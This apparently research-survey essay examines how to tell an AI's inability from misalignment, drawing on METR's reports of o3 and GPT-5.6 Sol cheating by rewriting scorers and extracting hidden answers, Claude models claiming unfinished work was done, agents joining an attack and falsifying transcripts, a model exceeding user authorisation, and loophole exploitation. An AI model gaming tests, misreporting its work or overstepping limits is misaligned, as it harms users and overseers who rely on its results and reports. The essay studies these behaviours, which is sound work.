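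For example, suppose you have 100 pulls left and know that machine A pays out 60% of the time. Machine B is equally likely to pay out 30% or 80% of the time. If you try B ten times, find that its rate is 30%, and switch back to A, you lose about three payouts compared with using A throughout. If its rate is 80% and you stay on B for all 100 pulls, you gain about 20. Assuming ten tries are enough to tell which rate B has, trying it is worth 8.5 extra payouts on average. A model with a knowing-doing gap might write out this reasoning and then choose A.

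Schmied and colleagues found that models explored too little. Besides the gap, they describe greediness, which means settling too early on whatever has worked best so far, and a bias towards frequent actions. After they used reinforcement learning to train the models on reasoning the models had written themselves, the models explored more and the gap narrowed.

The knowing-doing gap doesn't fit easily under either "cannot" or "does not want to". The model can choose machine B, since that only requires writing a different letter, and it has worked out that B is better. This is a failure of motivation if motivation includes habits, but choosing A need not serve a rival goal. The model may have a habit of repeating what has worked, and its reasoning may influence its final choice too weakly to overcome that habit. Schmied and colleagues call this an "inability", which is reasonable if using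 one's knowledge counts as a skill.

The habit would also be consistent. A model that chose A in every run would have low incoherence, so Hägele and colleagues' measure would put it in the same category as a model with a wrong goal.

The training's success is encouraging, but it depended on a good score. In a bandit problem, the payouts are exactly what the designers want the model to collect, so rewarding them strengthens the connection between good reasoning and good choices. The same kind of training with a worse score, the goblin reward, gave the models a habit that nobody wanted.

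The deleted database might involve a different gap, in which the model fails to apply what it knows rather than stating the right choice and then ignoring it. A model that can recognise a destructive command when asked about it may not check for one during a long job. Requiring the model to describe each command's effect before running it would probably help, but not if the model describes the effect correctly and runs the command anyway.

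### Reading motives into single incidents

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) warns researchers who study scheming against explaining vivid incidents, such as a deleted database or a disabled off switch, by what the AI wanted. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes and other primates could master human language. It argues that the earlier researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. It recommends that people who study scheming actively avoid the same mistakes.

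One of Hägele and colleagues' examples shows how an anecdote can mislead. They repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a two-choice question about being disconnected, and its answer changed almost every time. Someone who saw only one run could have published it as evidence that the model wants to survive, or that it doesn't, depending on the answer. The researchers chose this question because its answers varied unusually widely, so most questions wouldn't be as misleading.

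The warning is about method, so any particular report of scheming may still be right. It also applies to reassuring anecdotes. If a model sabotages one job in ten, most people who read a single transcript will see no sabotage.

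## How to test whether a system could have done what was wanted

A transcript shows what an AI system did, but not what else it could have done. To find that out, researchers have to change something about the situation and see whether the system's behaviour changes. They also need a definition of the failure they are looking for, and an influential one developed from a 2018 proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano.

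### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its competence. Suppose an assistant buys you apples because it thinks you like them, but you prefer oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get you what you wanted and was only wrong about what that was. Learning more about you would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

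One supporter liked the definition because it isolates the most urgent problem. An AI that is trying to help can still make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to wipe out humanity. A critic doubted that all the urgent problems are problems of motivation. A well-meaning AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement couldn't keep up, or fail to protect them from manipulation by other AIs. These risks are a good reason not to neglect competence, but they don't undermine the distinction between competence and motivation.

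Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "intention" or "motive" means for an AI. Nobody can directly observe what an AI is trying to do, so anyone using the definition needs a way to infer it from behaviour.

### The conditions in the Codex paper

OpenAI researchers suggested one in 2021. They were studying Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on public code and that was an ancestor of the models behind GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. According to Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a model is misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and

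1. it is capable of outputting A, and
2. it is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model's capabilities include abilities it doesn't normally use. Researchers can show that a model has such an ability by bringing it out with a better prompt, a little extra training, or changes to the model's internals. They can also show that the model can do a harder task that requires the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly separates *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from *absent* ones, which a model can acquire only through training. The line between them is blurry, because extra training meant to bring out an ability could have taught it instead. Chen and colleagues require that the method use much less data than pre-training and draw on what the model has already learned.

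These conditions are sufficient for misalignment but not necessary. For example, the hat-seeking drone meets them only if it can tell soldiers from civilians, but its learned goal is just as wrong if it can't.

### Buggy code in, buggy code out

Chen and colleagues applied the conditions to Codex using 158 short programming problems. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. They then gave Codex a new problem, either alone or after three solved examples that were all correct or all buggy.

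Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples, and the drop in quality was greater for larger models. Telling it to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little. Even the largest version of Codex solved only 28.8% of the full set of 164 problems in one attempt.

Because Codex wrote better code after correct examples, the researchers inferred that it could have written better code after buggy ones. They had weaker evidence that it could also tell what the user wanted. They assumed that a little training would be enough for Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

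They also considered whether the buggy examples had confused Codex so that it could no longer write good code. They thought this unlikely, because public code is full of such bugs and Codex was trained on many of them.

The correct examples may also have taught Codex something. To address this, one of the researchers later proposed counting improvement from a better prompt as evidence of misalignment only if the prompt wouldn't help a person do the task better. Three correct solutions to unrelated problems would tell a competent programmer very little about how to solve a fourth, so the Codex result seems to pass this test.

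### Later tests of unused ability

Researchers compare a model's performance under different conditions to find out what it can do. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines one such comparison for models that process images as well as text. A model attempts one step of a task with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, or with false ones. For example, if a model has to read the heights of two bars on a chart and subtract them, giving it the correct heights tests only its subtraction. Giving it false heights shows how easily false information misleads it.

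*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measured how fully models use their abilities. It tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, so it needed several to get a good estimate.

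The researchers also tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only job. From this they calculated how tall its towers would be if it used its measuring skill fully, and scored it as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, a model's towers should average 17 cm given how well it can measure, and they actually average 16.5 cm. The model gained 1.5 cm out of a predicted 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

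Most models fell short of 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its measuring skill predicted.

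A low score could also mean that a model didn't see how to combine the steps. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Long prompts didn't explain the drop either. But developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures once could be putting that goal ahead of the tower. The score shows that something other than ability held the models back, but it doesn't identify the cause. The tests date from March and April 2025. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because those kept inventing the environment's responses.

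### Whether anyone can tell from outside

Critics of the Codex conditions doubted that researchers could establish what a model is capable of without looking inside it. For example, a cashier who always gives the right change may not know how to subtract, because he can count up from the price to the amount the customer handed over. Similarly, a model that succeeds at a hard task may do so without performing the easier task that seems to be part of it. One critic concluded that success at the hard task shows only that the model has enough information to do the easier one.

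One of the Codex researchers agreed that the inference requires assumptions about the model's internals, but thought it was often good enough if roughly right. If you are worried that a model might use certain knowledge to outwit you, it matters little whether the model stores that knowledge separately or as part of something larger. The researcher also raised the opposite problem, that a model might use knowledge in its plans that no prompt or small amount of training could get it to state, much as people know things they can't put into words. So failing to bring out an ability is only modest evidence that the model lacks it.

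Looking inside the model may help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model navigating a grid to reach a goal. From the model's internal activity, the researchers decoded a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. If a model like this went the wrong way, its map could show whether it had misplaced the goal or had located it correctly but went elsewhere. But a grid is a very simple world, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no established way to attribute goals to such systems reliably.

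Even from outside a system, researchers can avoid some mistakes by testing it more than once. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a single wrong answer may come from a random slip, ambiguous wording or a scoring program that misreads the answer. A single right answer can also mislead, since someone guessing at a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Codex's score rose from 28.8% to 70.2% when researchers gave it 100 attempts per problem and counted any success, but a user who couldn't tell which attempt was correct wouldn't benefit. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts a capability as present only if performance stays clearly above a baseline when the question or prompt changes slightly.

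### What A and B stand for

The Codex conditions also give different results depending on what A and B are. If they are two specific programs, the model must be able to write the exact program the user prefers and recognise when the user wants it. A test this narrow reveals little about the model in general. Examples are also easy to cherry-pick, because even a model that guessed at random would sometimes appear to recognise which program the user wanted.

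If A and B are kinds of program, such as working and buggy ones, the test covers more cases but can give the wrong result. Users want code that works, but they also want it short, clear and easy to change. A model that fails on one of these may be doing as well as it can on all of them together. The Codex researcher replied that A should ideally be the best answer by the user's standards and B anything worse, but that narrower categories are easier to study and probably lead to the same conclusions for now. That seems right for the Codex experiment, since stopping a loop one step early makes a program wrong without making it clearer. The critic who raised the problem also thought this example would probably still hold.

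### Whether a text predictor has motives

Another critic objected to describing Codex as unmotivated. OpenAI had trained it to continue text, and the most likely continuation of buggy code is more buggy code. On this view, Codex did just what it was trained to do, and talking about its motivation suggests that it has aims of its own.

Chen and colleagues were unsure whether a model like Codex has intentions. They thought it was better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than to help the user. A defender of the experiment argued that users care whether a model solves their problem, not what its developers trained it for. The defender added that a model can lack the motivation to help without being motivated to do something else, just as Google Maps can know about traffic without having goals.

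The critic eventually accepted the word "misalignment" but still saw an advantage in a model with no lasting aims, because users can redirect it by changing the prompt. If motivation includes habits, Codex was motivated to match the text it was given. That is enough to explain why it wrote bad code when it could write better, without assuming a hidden plan.

### An assistant that edits the tests

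Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a program that sorts invoices into the wrong order. Three of the program's automatic tests fail. The assistant leaves the program alone and rewrites those tests to expect the wrong order, so all the tests pass but the invoices are still sorted incorrectly. The assistant may have been unable to fix the program, or it may have thought the user only wanted the tests to pass. Or it may have known what the user wanted and still aimed only to make the tests pass.

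If a coding assistant edited the tests instead of fixing the program, researchers can make the test files read-only and repeat the request many times, since a single run might reflect a random lapse rather than a consistent aim. If the assistant now fixes the program, it had the skill, so inability doesn't explain why it edited the tests. If it doesn't, it probably lacks the skill, but it may have found another shortcut, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Researchers also need tests that the assistant can't see, to check whether the program really works.

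**Can it say what the user wanted?** In a separate conversation, researchers can describe the request, show the assistant a change to the program and a change to the test, and ask which the user would prefer. They should include cases where the test is wrong and the user would want it corrected. Otherwise, an assistant that always chose to fix the program would appear to understand. Consistently right choices show that it can distinguish the two situations, as the Codex conditions require. They don't prove that it used this understanding during the original task, because the question may have drawn its attention to something it had overlooked. Wrong choices suggest that it misunderstood the request.

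**Does a small change restore the behaviour?** If the assistant repairs the program once "don't change the tests" is added to its instructions, it already had the skill. But that sentence is both informative and forceful, like the clearer shutdown instructions, so the improvement doesn't show whether the assistant had lacked information or motivation. "Take as long as you need" contains no information about the task, so an improvement after adding it would point towards motivation. Researchers could also give the assistant brief training in honest work on an unrelated task, such as summarising reports. That can't teach it much about sorting invoices, so if it then repairs programs, the training has probably changed how it uses a skill it already had. Training on thousands of repaired programs, by contrast, might teach it the skill. If no small change works, the skill may be missing, but this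 is weak evidence about a system that hides its abilities.

| Fixes the program when tests are locked | Can say what the user wanted | Likeliest explanation of the edited tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It had the skill and the understanding but pursued passing tests |
| Yes | No | It misunderstood the request |
| No | Yes | It couldn't repair the program and covered this up |
| No | No | It lacked both skill and understanding, so its motives remain unclear |

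The third row shows why researchers have to apply the test to one task at a time. An assistant that can't repair the program isn't misaligned for failing to do so. But it could have told the user that it was stuck, and if it knew that the user would have preferred this, it meets the Codex conditions for misalignment on the task of reporting its work honestly. Schools use a similar comparison to tell whether a student is unable or unwilling to do a task.

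### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers can study the difference between an agent's skill and its goal more easily when they control everything it sees in training. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which also describes the key-collecting agent, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

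The researchers counted failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralization, in which it reached the end of the level without the coin. An agent that can get through a whole level can presumably reach most coins placed partway along it, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for the missed coins.

Picking up the coin isn't good evidence of the right goal either, because an agent running to the right will often bump into it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that even a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, which the paper suggests may be just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

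To find out what the agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so its goal seems to have been to move right, not to reach the wall. But the agent's critic, the part that estimates how good a situation is, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. Even in this simple agent, the critic and the part that chose actions had learned different goals.

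CoinRun shows that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. It doesn't show that an agent can understand the intended goal and ignore it, because nothing in the results suggests that this agent recognised the coin as the point of the game. In that respect, the agent resembles the drone whose only concept of a soldier is a person in a hat.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that when the coin's position varied within the last fifth of the level during training, the agent also learned to find it elsewhere. Because these agents were trained differently from the start, the results show how to produce a better goal, but they don't show that the original agent already had one it wasn't using.

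Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test, which compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that reliably went to where the goal used to be. An agent that had memorised one route and moved randomly when it started somewhere else got 0.07. The calculation worked because every possible goal was a square on the grid. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and nobody could list all the goals a language model might have.

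### When the score depends on the diagnosis

If a model cheats on a test of its abilities, the result is hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

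| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a figure of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. A figure of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, but it concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model probably wasn't far beyond the state of the art.

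Counting a cheating attempt as a failure or a success involves a guess about what the model could have done. If the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly, counting its cheating as failure underestimates its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with software skills it may not have, although finding a hidden answer takes some skill. Leaving the attempts out avoids both guesses, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

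Closing each loophole and running the tasks again would be the equivalent of locking the tests. This would work only for the cheating that METR had detected, and METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat. METR was somewhat reassured because it found this model's misbehaviour fairly easy to see. It says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

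## Evidence from systems that state the user's intention and act against it

METR had caught other models cheating on its tasks a year before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2025 it described how o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, got high scores without doing the work. METR also asked o3 whether the user wanted this, which gave some evidence of what the model understood, separate from how it behaved.

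### How o3 cheated and what it said when asked

The tasks in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* involved software development and AI research. METR had first tried them on people and language models to make sure the instructions were clear. One task asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scoring code timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program found and returned the answer that the scoring code had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time. On a programming contest task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that gave every solution a perfect score.

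o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, METR's general collection of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder. The true rates could be considerably higher, because METR's two ways of finding cheating each missed cases that the other caught.

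When METR showed o3 its own plan for the graphics-chip task and asked whether it followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes" after cheating, so it wasn't simply admitting fault whenever asked. METR concluded that such models can understand what users want but seem misaligned with it. METR contrasted them with an older AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which didn't understand what the objects in the game represented and so couldn't have known that it was cheating.

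METR also tried making its wishes clearer by adding different instructions to the prompt of another RE-Bench task. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 50% to 85%. METR also thought o3 would find the story obviously contrived, so o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

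Perhaps o3 treated the tasks as puzzles in which finding a trick was part of the challenge. METR considers this possible, especially for tasks that already call for hacking skills. It would explain the cheating under the original instructions quite well, but it doesn't explain as well why o3 kept cheating after METR asked it not to.

Sometimes o3 had a wrong belief as well as a wrong goal. In one programming task, it often wrongly assumed that the answers to the contest questions were stored and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training, though it admits that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

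The people who tried METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated as the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally someone used one.

o3 is now an old model, and cheating varies a lot between models. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 models on which the newest Claude models never exploited a loophole and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. Making the test environment harder to exploit cut the cheating by 87.7%. A score of zero is only modestly reassuring, however. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with deliberately planted loopholes and found that how much a model cheated in one setting didn't predict how much it cheated in another.

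### The same understanding with different behaviour

METR could see that o3 wasn't pursuing the user's goal but had to guess what it was pursuing instead. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) avoided this problem in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* by giving models a goal that conflicted with the user's. They told each model that it had a number of objects, such as gold rings, and should keep as many as it could, but had to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the objects.

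Someone who asks for some gold rings almost certainly wants more than one. A model that knows this but hands over a single ring shows loophole behaviour, which is acting on a possible but unintended reading of a request while knowing the intended one. The researchers checked whether the models knew the intended reading by asking them separately if the user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the 14 models answered correctly every time, and the other three were among the smaller ones.

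| Model | Correct about what the user meant | What it gave the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | One object in 318 of 480 trials |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Usually one object, even when it had 10,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | More than one, but not many more when it had a larger supply |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | More than one, and more when it had a larger supply |

These four models understood the request equally well, as far as the question could measure, but behaved differently, so something other than understanding must have made the difference. Careful weighing of costs doesn't seem to explain it, because the models that used the loophole did so whether the objects were cheap or expensive. The researchers would expect a person to be more generous with paper clips than with sports cars.

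The result has limited implications for misalignment because the experimenters supplied the conflicting goal. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often training gives models such goals. Llama was following an instruction to keep as many rings as possible, and handing over one ring arguably satisfied everything it had been told. A shop assistant told to give away as few free samples as possible might likewise give just one to a customer who asked for some. The models are also several generations behind most of the field.

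In a second experiment, the models played a card game with an ambiguous rule. In one example, a player earned 10 points if the card was "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The card was a black heart with an H on it. The player gets 10 points if the H is enough by itself, but 90 if the card must also be diamond-shaped.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet initially read the rule in the first way and got 10 points. It then noted that it had to get as many points as possible, looked for another reading, and claimed 90.

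A model might always read such rules in the same way, so the researchers paired each example with one in which the two payouts were swapped. They converted the points to a scale on which the lower payout counts as 0 and the higher as 100. A model that sticks to one reading averages 50, because it gets the higher payout in one example of each pair and the lower payout in the other, while a model that always chooses the more profitable reading averages 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took advantage of the ambiguity more than any other model, but its average was far from 100.

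The researchers also gave the models an ambiguous tax law and told them to keep the tax low. Larger models tended to choose the reading with the lower tax. But when the researchers asked which outcome the government would prefer, Llama-3.1-70B chose the higher tax only 7% of the time, and Qwen-2.5-72B only 4%. Some models reasoned that high rates could harm the economy or even reduce revenue. A model that believes the government wants people to pay less isn't knowingly acting against the government's wishes when it picks the lower tax. Without the question about the government's preference, the tax results would have looked like further evidence that models knowingly exploit loopholes.

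### Work that a model reports as finished

Cheating and loopholes are fairly easy to recognise in a test, but Redwood Research's April 2026 post describes a less obvious problem in ordinary work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Its examples include the unfinished jobs that Opus 4.5 admitted to only when asked, along with several similar cases.

In one case, an AI ran a script to set up some new computers. The script reported errors, but the AI told the author the job was done. The author later found that the computers didn't work properly, and when asked, the AI turned out to know the script had failed. Another AI was combining several attempts at a task, one of which had got an impressive score by blatantly cheating. The AI didn't clearly mention this in its summary, and the author wasted time improving the combined version. When the author asked about cheating, the AI immediately identified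 it.

The author often can't tell misalignment from a lack of ability. For example, when a difficult task has complicated constraints, the AI often drops some of them and solves an easier problem that is obviously of no use. The author thinks this is partly because the AI doesn't understand the constraints, but it may also be that the AI got away with this in training and so doesn't check whether its easier version is acceptable. The author is more confident that an AI is misaligned when it keeps quiet about its own cheating.

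The author suspects that a mixture of habits that did well in training, rather than a coherent plan, makes the models' work look successful. If the scorer can't easily check a task, a model may score higher by skipping a part it would visibly get wrong and not mentioning the omission. Training that rewards this would make the model more likely to do it on other tasks too.

The timing of the unfinished work fits this explanation. Opus 4.5 usually stopped early when it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at once. In some training environments, exceeding that limit may have made it fail the task. Opus 4.6 has a limit five times as large and left work badly incomplete much less often, and the author attributes most of the improvement to the larger limit. A habit of finishing before space runs out would produce this pattern without any wish to deceive the user.

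These examples come from one person's experience, with very few measured rates, and the author admits guessing about causes. The author also gives AIs unusually long and difficult jobs that are hard to check, and expects people who work closely with an AI on typical programming tasks to see fewer problems. Still, the examples are useful because nobody gave the models a conflicting goal, as Choi and colleagues did, or tried to tempt them into cheating.

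### Incidents from the summer and autumn of 2026

Some more recent failures were more serious. In July, OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help other agents cheat on a test and were generally inclined to help them. If the investigators are right, ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the agents' failure.

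In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

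Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Opus 4.5 had nearly the opposite problem, stopping too soon. Rewarding a model for completing more tasks might fix the laziness but also teach it to ignore limits that get in the way. OpenAI hasn't said that this happened, and it plans to investigate the cause.

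The press coverage of Astra doesn't include a separate test of what the model understood. The model may have misjudged how much the user had authorised, which would be a failure of understanding. Its inaccurate reports of its actions are harder to explain that way, because a user who asks what a model did clearly wants an accurate answer. But a model can also give an inaccurate report because it has lost track of what it did during a long job.

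### Hallucination and flattery

Hallucination is a disputed case. Current models can readily state that users want true statements, but it is less clear whether a model knows it is guessing when it invents a date or a book title.

Brennan's argument that hallucination is misalignment depends on how training scores answers. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing somebody's birthplace correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing averages 0.2 points and "I don't know" earns 0, so training will favour guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so training will favour "I don't know", which still earns 0.

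Researchers could use the same two scoring rules to test whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. They would ask the model a few thousand questions, stating one of the two rules in each prompt. If it answers "I don't know" much more often under the second rule, mainly on questions it would have got wrong, it can tell, and inability doesn't explain its guesses under the first rule. If it gives up as often on questions it would have got right as on those it would have got wrong, it probably can't tell. Many models would presumably fall somewhere in between, and their hallucinations would be due partly to misalignment and partly to a lack of ability.

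*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, includes sycophancy as one type and defines it as agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, to gain approval at the expense of accuracy. Because this definition includes a motive, agreement alone does not establish sycophancy, since a model can also agree with a user for a good reason.

Suppose a model thinks the answer to a question is 60% likely to be A and 40% likely to be B. A user who is right about such questions 80% of the time says it is B. The chance of B rises to 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 73%, so the model should change its answer. The change would look like flattery to anyone who believed the answer was A.

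This defence is weaker for the flattery experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, because users who say they like an argument give the model little information about its quality. The model could, however, have taken their remark as a hint about what kind of feedback they wanted. To separate these explanations, experimenters could tell the model that the user likes the argument but that a teacher will read the verdict and wants a strict assessment. If the model becomes critical, it can detect the faults, and its earlier praise had more to do with pleasing the user or guessing what feedback the user wanted. A second version, in which the user asks for strict feedback, would help to distinguish those two.

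### Whether the model used what it knew

The admissions by o3 and Opus 4.5 came after the models had acted, so they don't prove that either model was using its knowledge of the user's wishes while it worked. Someone who goes out and leaves the oven on can tell you immediately that it should be off, but that doesn't mean they wanted to leave it on.

One of Redwood Research's own examples supports this objection. The author had AIs write questions that each needed several steps of reasoning, and the first version of the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When the author asked to see some of the data, the AI presented it without comment, but it noticed the mistake at once when asked whether there were any issues. That question may have prompted the AI to look for mistakes for the first time. Asking a model "Did you complete the full instructions?" may also prompt it to compare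 its work with the instructions for the first time.

A model's answer about its own behaviour may also be a new judgement rather than a memory. When METR asked o3 about its plan, o3 could have worked out from the plan that it broke the rules, as another model could have. Opus 4.5 once cited time constraints that didn't exist, and when an author at Redwood Research questioned this, it said it had been looking for an excuse to stop. The author thinks the model probably has too little access to its own workings for this answer to mean much more than another AI's interpretation of the transcript.

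If o3 cheated only because it wasn't thinking about the user's wishes, an instruction not to cheat, given before it acted, should have made a large difference, but it made almost none. This is stronger evidence that o3 knew what it was doing than the ten "no" answers are. But the two findings come from different tasks, and o3 may not have considered its plans on the second task to be cheating. A better experiment would have o3 propose a plan, ask it whether the user would approve, and then let it choose whether to go ahead.

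Redwood Research's author also tried reminders. Having Opus 4.5 go through a checklist before it stopped helped somewhat, and having a second AI review the work helped further, so inattention may well explain part of the problem. But the model also skipped steps and made up excuses. Eventually the author let it stop only by writing a particular sentence, roughly a promise that it had done the whole job and gone through the checklist. The model sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. Forgetfulness is a poor explanation for that, because the sentence itself described what the model should have done.

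The direction of the mistakes is also informative. If a forgetful assistant were as likely to undersell its work as to oversell it, the chance that ten mistaken reports would all oversell it would be 1 in 1,024. Redwood Research's author very often saw models exaggerate their success and almost never saw one say that it might have done a bad job. This isn't decisive, since a model that can't detect its own mistakes will also oversell every time. The evidence is more persuasive when the model can identify the mistakes as soon as someone asks.

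If a model's mistakes consistently make its work look better, the model has a motivational problem in the broad sense that includes habits, even if it never thinks about the user's wishes while it works. Developers still need to train out a habit of skipping checks that might reveal a failure.

### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. These records can show what a model was considering at the time, which helps somewhat with the problem of answers given afterwards. METR built a classifier to detect signs of reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, including o3's private reasoning. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 records the classifier rated most suspicious and 10 random ones. METR confirmed that the suspicious records contained reasoning about reward hacking, and that this reasoning closely matched what o3 had said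 openly in its output. o3 was evidently considering the cheats while it worked, though a record of planning a cheat doesn't always show the model thinking that the user would object.

When a user asked for some pencils, Llama-3.1-70B wrote that "some" typically implies a small, unspecified quantity, and that it would interpret the word to mean one so that it could keep as many pencils as possible. It took both the ambiguity and its own instructions into account when it decided.

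Choi and colleagues nevertheless warn that they can't know whether such reasoning faithfully explains what a model does. A model might choose an action for one reason and write down another. Opus 4.5's imaginary time constraints may be an example. Researchers can investigate this by editing the written reasoning before the model acts. Suppose they replace Llama's argument for handing over one pencil with an argument for handing over five. If Llama still hands over one, its original argument probably didn't determine the number.

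If a model's written reasoning leaves out the user's wishes, that is weak evidence that the model ignored them, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers. For example, o3's private reasoning was terse and often not in complete sentences. Reasoning that states the user's wishes and then plans to go against them is much better evidence, since it is hard to see how the model could have written it without some grasp of both the wishes and the plan.

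Records of actions can also be unreliable. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though all the cases the researchers saw were small. The agents did this to fool an automatic scorer. They made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full transcripts could have read that too.

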